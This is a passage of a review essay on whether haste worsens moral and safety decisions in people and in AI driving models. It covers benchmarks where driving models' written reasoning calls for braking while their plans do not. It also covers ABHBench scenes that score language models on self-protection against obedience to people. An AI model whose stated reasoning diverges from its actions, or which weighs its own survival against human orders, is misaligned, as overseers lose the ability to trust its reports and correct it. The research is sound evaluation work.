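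The programme's surprises were also less varied than those a robot could meet on a street, because its evaluators worked from a list of eight types of novelty, including new objects, actions and goals. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which tests language-model agents that work through a computer's command line, criticises earlier research for mostly choosing in advance which kinds of change to study.

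### Seeing a pedestrian and driving on

In November 2026, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tested in *ReactBench-AD* whether driving models react to a plainly visible hazard. They took 4,273 real driving scenes and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the vehicle would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes had to come from the object. An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the edited images.

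The six models, all with publicly available weights, reacted weakly. Four are vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into driving plans, and two build on video generators. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a pedestrian standing 2 s ahead, but 62% of its plans were unsafe. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, a pedestrian 2 s ahead is about 22 m away, and hard braking stops a car within 8 m. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, 35% of the plans from another model, AutoVLA, changed by less than 5 cm on average.

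In most scenes with a pedestrian, the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor Alpamayo 2 mentioned the person and called for the car to slow down or stop, but the plans that followed usually included too little braking. Even when the researchers supplied an explicit instruction to stop immediately, most plans still led to a collision. The models' reasoning was worse for stationary cars, which it described as stationary in only a third of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and a quarter for Alpamayo 2.

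*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Alpamayo 1.5 fails in this way. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane, 58% of its plans ran into the obstacle. A simple program could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was there. But the planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. Removing that speed history changed the plan's forward motion about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 m.

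ReactBench-AD scores a single plan per scene, so a car that replanned as it got closer might still brake in time. Cercola and colleagues tested this in another simulator. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, it slowed somewhat but still hit the vehicle in 13. A novelty alarm would not have helped, because the model already had the information it needed and did not use it.

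Training for ordinary driving may be part of the cause. Theodoridis and colleagues compared versions of another model, ReCogDrive, from successive stages of its training. Its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its reactions to the inserted objects weakened. Drivers rarely have to brake hard for something in their path, so the training data for a model that imitates them contains few examples of it.

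### Whether a repair covers the unforeseen

Theodoridis and colleagues then taught ReCogDrive to brake. They created 11,742 training scenes with an object in the vehicle's path. For each scene, they calculated a plan that would stop the car 1 m short of the object or, if that was impossible, slow it as much as possible. They added an equal number of scenes with objects beside the path, so that the model would not learn to brake for everything, and mixed in ordinary driving. The training took only 276 steps and changed only the part of the model that produces movements.

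| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cars: safe plans gained by reacting | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Animals, which were absent from the added scenes: safe plans gained by reacting | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles: share of plans that were safe | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score on ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

These figures include objects only 0.5 s away, some of which no car could have avoided.

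Theodoridis and colleagues argue that the possible dangers on the road are unlimited, but useful responses, such as emergency braking, are far fewer. Engineers could therefore teach a model each response and rely on the model's general knowledge to recognise when to use it. The results with animals support this, because the trained model often braked for animals even though its added training included none.

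A sceptic can reply that the engineers anticipated that something might stand in the way, and that an animal is an example of this. The fallen cable is a harder test because it is thin, lies flat and looks easy to drive over. Braking is also sometimes the wrong response. If a truck is reversing towards the car, the car should move, and if somebody is trapped underneath it, the car should stay where it is. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test any of these situations.

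The repair applies one response to a wide range of obstacles, but it doesn't cover every unforeseen situation, because engineers still have to think of the other responses. It is a real advance over listing every obstacle, since obstacles in the road are among the most common dangers a car meets.

Cercola and colleagues repaired Alpamayo 1.5 without any training, using a program that pushed the model's plan away from an obstacle while the model was generating it. Given the obstacle's exact position, the program cut the share of plans that hit it from 58% to 14.5% and eliminated all 13 collisions in the repeated-planning test. In places that were new to the program, it estimated the position from the model's own image data and cut the share from 65% to 12%. But somebody has to decide what counts as an obstacle, and Cercola and colleagues say that triggering the repair reliably in surroundings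 that look very different remains unsolved.

Neither repair teaches a car how serious a collision would be. In ReCogDrive's training plans, the car stops 1 m short of either a parked car or a pedestrian, as if hitting them were equally bad. Using the same distance does no harm while the car can avoid both, but it gives the car no basis for choosing if it has to hit one.

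## Whether deciding quickly makes moral decisions worse

A car that has recognised the boy but cannot stop in time has a fraction of a second to choose what to hit. Psychologists have tested whether people make worse moral decisions when hurried, mostly by giving some of them a few seconds to answer a moral question and making others wait. Their results conflict. The clearest harm from haste appeared in a driving simulator, where people steered into obstacles even though the other lane was empty.

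### The theory that haste favours rules

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene developed the best-known theory on the subject from a puzzle about the trolley problem. Most people would pull a switch so that the trolley kills one person instead of five, but they would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (Greene, 2009) attributes the difference to two mental processes. An automatic emotional response makes people reject the push, while controlled reasoning favours sacrificing one person to save five. The switch triggers less of the emotional response, so people usually follow the reasoning.

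Greene calls the first kind of judgement characteristically deontological and the second characteristically utilitarian. If the theory is right, people in a hurry should reject the push more often, because they don't have time to finish the reasoning that might overrule their first reaction. Hurrying should have less effect on their judgements about the switch.

Some of the early evidence did not hold up. In 2001, Greene and colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of harming somebody directly than to reject it. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that in several of the dilemmas there was no good reason for the harm. Nearly everybody rejected the harm quickly in those cases, which lowered the average time for a "no". The difference disappeared without those dilemmas, and Greene accepted that these data did not support his theory.

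Greene's team had already run a better test. In 2008, they asked 82 people to judge dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. Tasks like this put people under "cognitive load", which leaves less attention for reasoning. Under load, utilitarian answers took about 0.75 s longer and the other answers took no longer, but people gave utilitarian answers just as often. The theory predicts that load makes utilitarian answers both slower and less frequent, so the results matched only half of the prediction. In traffic, though, an extra 0.75 s would be longer than the total time the car has to decide.

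Greene also reports that, without cognitive load, people who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than other answers. Their quick answer may have been the one they were used to giving.

### Eight seconds or three minutes

*Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) was the first study to vary decision time itself. It gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas. Half had at most 8 s to answer after reading each one, and the other half had to think for 3 minutes. In three of the dilemmas, somebody had to harm a person directly as the means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Hurried students rejected the harm in 52% of these cases, compared with 31% for students who had to wait. In the other seven dilemmas, the time made no significant difference.

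A second experiment with 80 students replaced the time limits with instructions to answer intuitively or to deliberate, and the results were similar. Suter and Hertwig also distracted another 34 students for 3 minutes before asking for an intuitive answer. These students also rejected the harm in 31% of cases, although they had not spent the time reasoning about it. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the students had processed the dilemma unconsciously. A simpler possibility is that the first emotional reaction fades by itself.

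*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger experiment with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and half had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the other group 45.3%, not a significant difference. For the footbridge dilemma, the result was the opposite of what Greene predicted.

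| Experiment | Dilemma | Approved of the sacrifice when hurried | Approved with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, time limits | three with direct harm as a means | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, instructions | the same three | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | switch | 66% | 59% |
| Tinghög and colleagues | poisonous fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% |
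| Tinghög and colleagues | lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

Suter and Hertwig's students needed about 27 s just to read a dilemma. If Tinghög and colleagues' participants read at the same speed, their 35 s limit left the hurried ones about 8 s to decide, as in the earlier experiment. The slow group had to think for 3 minutes in Suter and Hertwig's experiment but could answer after 35 s in Tinghög and colleagues', so some of its members may have thought for only a few seconds longer than the hurried group. That could explain why Tinghög and colleagues found no overall effect, but not why haste made people more willing to push the man.

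Guessing may explain part of the pattern. If haste makes some people press a button at random, their answers will be half "yes" and half "no", which pulls the total towards 50%. The hurried students in Suter and Hertwig's experiments approved of the sacrifice in 48% and 50% of the difficult cases, and the hurried group in the footbridge case also moved towards 50%. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise the whole field for overlooking this. Researchers usually count every "yes" as utilitarian reasoning and every "no" as deontological reasoning, which ignores mistakes and other ways of deciding. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because answers about the switch moved away from 50% under time pressure, and Suter and Hertwig's hurried students were not close to 50% in the dilemmas where the harm was a side effect.

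Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used four methods meant to encourage or prevent careful thought: occupying people's attention, tiring them beforehand, prompting them to reflect or to trust their intuition, and limiting or extending their time. On average, answers were slightly more utilitarian with careful thought, as Greene predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significant when Rehren looked only at dilemmas with direct physical harm, where Greene's theory should work best.

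If an effect does not show up clearly among 14,003 people, it is probably small on average, though it could still be large for particular dilemmas. It may depend on how many people are at stake. Quinlan and Cohen describe experiments in which Trémolière and Bonnefon asked whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save either five or 500. Under cognitive load, fewer people approved of killing one to save five, but load made no difference when the sacrifice would save 500. Time pressure had a similar effect. This fits Greene's theory if saving 500 people is so clearly better that nobody needs to reason about it. But critics note that people with plenty of time approved about equally often for five and for 500, and conclude that pressure made people pay attention to the numbers.

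### Whether the first answer is the rule

Studies that use time limits compare different people, or the same people on different occasions. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019), a set of four studies, used a more direct method. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then had time to think and answered the same dilemma again. In at least one of the studies, they also had to memorise a pattern of dots and meet a deadline for the first answer, which made it hard to reason before giving it.

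According to Quinlan and Cohen's summary of the results, people chose the utilitarian answer both times in about 74% of cases. In about 11%, they switched from the deontological to the utilitarian answer, as Greene's theory predicts, and in about 10% they gave the deontological answer twice. About seven in eight of those who ended with a utilitarian answer had therefore started with it, and so had no contrary first reaction to overrule.

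In the three studies in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people who gave deontological answers, which follow a moral rule, were less confident when the rule conflicted with saving more lives, even while a demanding second task occupied their attention. This suggests that people immediately consider both the rule and the number of lives at stake, and that the stronger consideration determines their answer.

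Greene conceded in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that there is a compelling case against the idea that sacrificial dilemmas set a fast process against a slow one. He still defends the distinction between emotional and rational processes, mainly because of studies of people with brain injuries. He may well be right, but the distinction no longer gives much reason to expect people to follow rules when hurried and count lives when they have time.

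In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences.

### Choosing a lane in one second

Most of these experiments use written stories and give people far longer than an emergency would. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment much closer to the problem of the boy in the road. In it, 105 people sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban street. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups. Drivers had 4 s to choose a lane in some trials and 1 s in others.

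One lane was occasionally empty, which made the right choice obvious. Drivers still hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had 4 s, and in 12.0% when they had 1 s. A driver who chose at random would hit it half the time, so a 12.0% error rate is what we would expect if people picked a lane at random in about a quarter of the 1 s trials. Each condition had only about 100 such trials, so the comparison is between roughly three mistakes and a dozen. Even so, these mistakes are better evidence of harm from haste than a change from "yes" to "no" about the footbridge, because no moral theory recommends hitting somebody when the next lane is free.

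Haste also made the other choices less consistent. Sütfeld and colleagues gave each obstacle a value *v* that best explained the drivers' choices. Apart from a small adjustment for the lane the car started in, the probability of sparing A and hitting B is:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v*(A) − *v*(B))))

When drivers had 4 s to choose, the model gave a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which means the boy has a 65% chance of being spared if the choice is between the two. The model predicted 92% of these choices correctly. When drivers had 1 s, it predicted only 81%, and the range of values shrank by half. If the difference between the boy and the man also halved, the boy's chance would fall to 58%. Hurried drivers mostly seemed to have the same priorities, but they acted on them less reliably.

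The drivers changed lanes slightly more often when they had 1 s than when they had 4 s, so being short of time did not make them freeze. They were reluctant to leave the starting lane only when they had 4 s. This reluctance resembles a rule against actively causing harm, so the result is roughly the opposite of what Greene's theory would suggest, although the effect was small and mattered mainly when the two obstacles were of the same kind.

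Sütfeld and colleagues see the inconsistency as a reason to let algorithms make such decisions. A program that applies the same values every time would be more consistent, but those values could be wrong. For example, the boy's higher value depends on age, which Germany's ethics commission does not allow a car to consider. A program can also make simple mistakes. The driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested often failed to brake enough for a pedestrian in plain view.

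Another virtual-reality experiment suggests that people need very little time to make a simple comparison of numbers. Skulmowski and colleagues put people in the cockpit of a trolley and gave them 2.5 seconds to choose between a track with one person and a track with several. They saved the larger group in 96% of the trials. Staying on course was impossible, so people could not avoid choosing by doing nothing, and the choice involved no direct physical violence.

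It is less clear how well such tests predict what people would do on a real road. The two studies in *How does the method change what we measure?* compared traffic dilemmas in virtual reality with written versions and found only minor shifts in people's choices. The shift was much larger for the footbridge dilemma in an experiment by Francis and colleagues, as described by Sütfeld and colleagues. About 10% of people who read the dilemma said they would push the man, but up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* covers driving decisions and other applied dilemmas, such as those in the helping professions.

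### When something is at stake

Some experiments involve real consequences instead of imagined harm. Participants in Tinghög and colleagues' study also decided four times whether to keep a small sum of money or give it to a charity, knowing that one of their decisions might be paid out. A 7-second limit did not make them more or less generous.

In an experiment described by Quinlan and Cohen, participants stood in front of an electroshock machine connected to two cages. They were told that five mice would receive a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. Only 16% chose to let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of those who read about the same choice. Answers to written dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. A robot that learned from people's written judgements might therefore act differently from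 the same people in an emergency.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels acted as drone operators. In each trial, they had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with or without a recommendation from an AI system. Some cases were clear because nobody else was at risk or an attack was plainly unjustified. In the difficult cases, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding fire could harm allied troops.

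Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly right, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates. With only 36 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but give no figures for how often participants followed its advice.

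Time pressure did make participants feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 when they had 15 s and 70.8 when they had 4 s. The AI's advice had a larger effect, lowering the rating from 75.2 to 69.1. Both changes are small, and feeling less responsible does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, though it might if operators stop checking the advice. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people managing unmanned vehicles detected fewer of the automated system's errors when they had 12 s per decision than when they had 25 s. Asking a person to approve a robot's decision within a few seconds may therefore add little protection, even if the person is watching and reacts in time.

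### Whether longer reasoning helps a language model

Language models can also answer at once or reason first. Reasoning first helped GPT-4 recognise dangerous scenes in Sinha and colleagues' air-taxi test. Choices between harms are harder to score than recognising danger, because people disagree about the right answer.

*ABHBench* tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 with and without its "thinking" mode, which allows a comparison between the two modes. In its scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, a model plays an android that has to weigh human safety, human orders and its own survival. In one scene, the android's owner orders it to stay still while a child is in danger. The researchers asked for each decision many times and changed the order of the options. Scores run from 0 to 1.

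| What the score measures | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting people from harm | 0.631 | 0.586 |
| Obeying people | 0.459 | 0.293 |
| Protecting itself | 0.482 | 0.535 |
| Making the same choice when the options change order | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Making the same choice when asked again | 0.931 | 0.885 |

The last score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that choose option *i*, and there are *k* options, the certainty of a decision is:

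certainty = 1 − (−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ) / log₂ *k*

A model choosing between two options scores 1 for consistency if it always makes the same choice, 0.53 if it splits its answers 90 to 10, and 0 if it splits them evenly. The reasoning model o3-mini split its answers almost evenly in one scene, choosing to push an aggressive man away 51.7% of the time. Its written reasoning included arguments for both options. In another scene, it chose to take a gun from a child's father in 64.4% of cases when that option was listed first and in 39.0% when it was listed second.

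By these scores, reasoning made Claude Sonnet 3.7 slightly less consistent. Some of that drop may come from how the researchers sampled the answers. They ran the ordinary models at a low "temperature", a setting that makes repeated answers more alike, but not every reasoning model has that setting. The lower obedience score is not necessarily a fault, since a model has to disobey to protect the child.

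The direction of the change also depended on the question. In three short written dilemmas, the thinking version chose to sacrifice an android for the benefit of people more often than the ordinary version. When the sacrifice would preserve information that could save a human life, the rate rose from 61.0% to 95.8%. In the other two dilemmas, it rose by less than three percentage points. But in the longer scenes from the game, the thinking version protected people slightly less. Reasoning can change a model's verdict, but these results give no reason to expect a consistent direction.

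How the researchers presented a dilemma could matter even more. One written dilemma, in which an android must shoot another to get vital information, also occurs in the game. GPT-4.1 mini always shot in the written version but never in the scene with pictures and dialogue. Nine of the twelve models changed their choices significantly between the two versions. A robot maker that tested a model only on written dilemmas could therefore misjudge how it would act on camera images, however long the model reasoned.

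We can learn little about deadlines from these results, because the game stops while the models think and the researchers set the reasoning effort to one level, "medium", where they could choose it. The models are also several generations behind the best current ones. A test of time pressure would give one model the same scenes with several reasoning limits and keep every other setting the same. The world would also keep moving while the model reasoned, as it did when Xu and colleagues counted collisions.

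### What carries over to robots

The experiments on people give no general reason to think that deciding quickly in itself makes a robot's moral decisions worse. A change of verdict is not necessarily a mistake. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against assuming that slow thinking is correct by definition. If haste makes a person refuse to push the man off the footbridge, a utilitarian will consider the decision worse and a defender of individual rights will consider it better. Scheutz and Arnold could add that relying on rules makes sense when there is no time to check the facts.

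What counts as quick for a person does not carry over to a robot either. One second is very little time for a driver and too little for a large language model that needs 5 s per decision, but a planner that takes 77 ms could finish its calculation a dozen times in that second. The effect of haste on a robot depends on which parts of its calculation are unfinished at the deadline. Hurried people seem to lose some control over their choices in general, while a program that runs out of time skips whatever its engineers scheduled last. If the last step is checking whether somebody is in a parked car, haste will repeatedly endanger people in parked cars. Engineers can change this by moving the check earlier, which nobody can do for a human driver.

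Sütfeld and colleagues' method applies to robots better than their numerical results do. Engineers could run a car's software through the same simulated emergencies with different time limits. They could include some emergencies in which one lane is empty, where any collision would be a mistake by any standard. When both lanes are occupied, they could compare each hurried decision with the one the software makes when it has unlimited time.

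Suppose, as an invented example, that a car's hurried and unhurried decisions differ in 40 of 1,000 dilemmas. In 25 of them, the hurried car swerved before it had checked inside the parked car, and hit somebody it would otherwise have avoided. Haste caused these failures, and the engineers can try to fix them. In the other 15, the car had all the relevant facts both times, but the longer calculation gave more weight to a small difference in risk between two pedestrians. More computing cannot settle which decision was better in these 15 cases, so people have to judge them, which they can do without a deadline.
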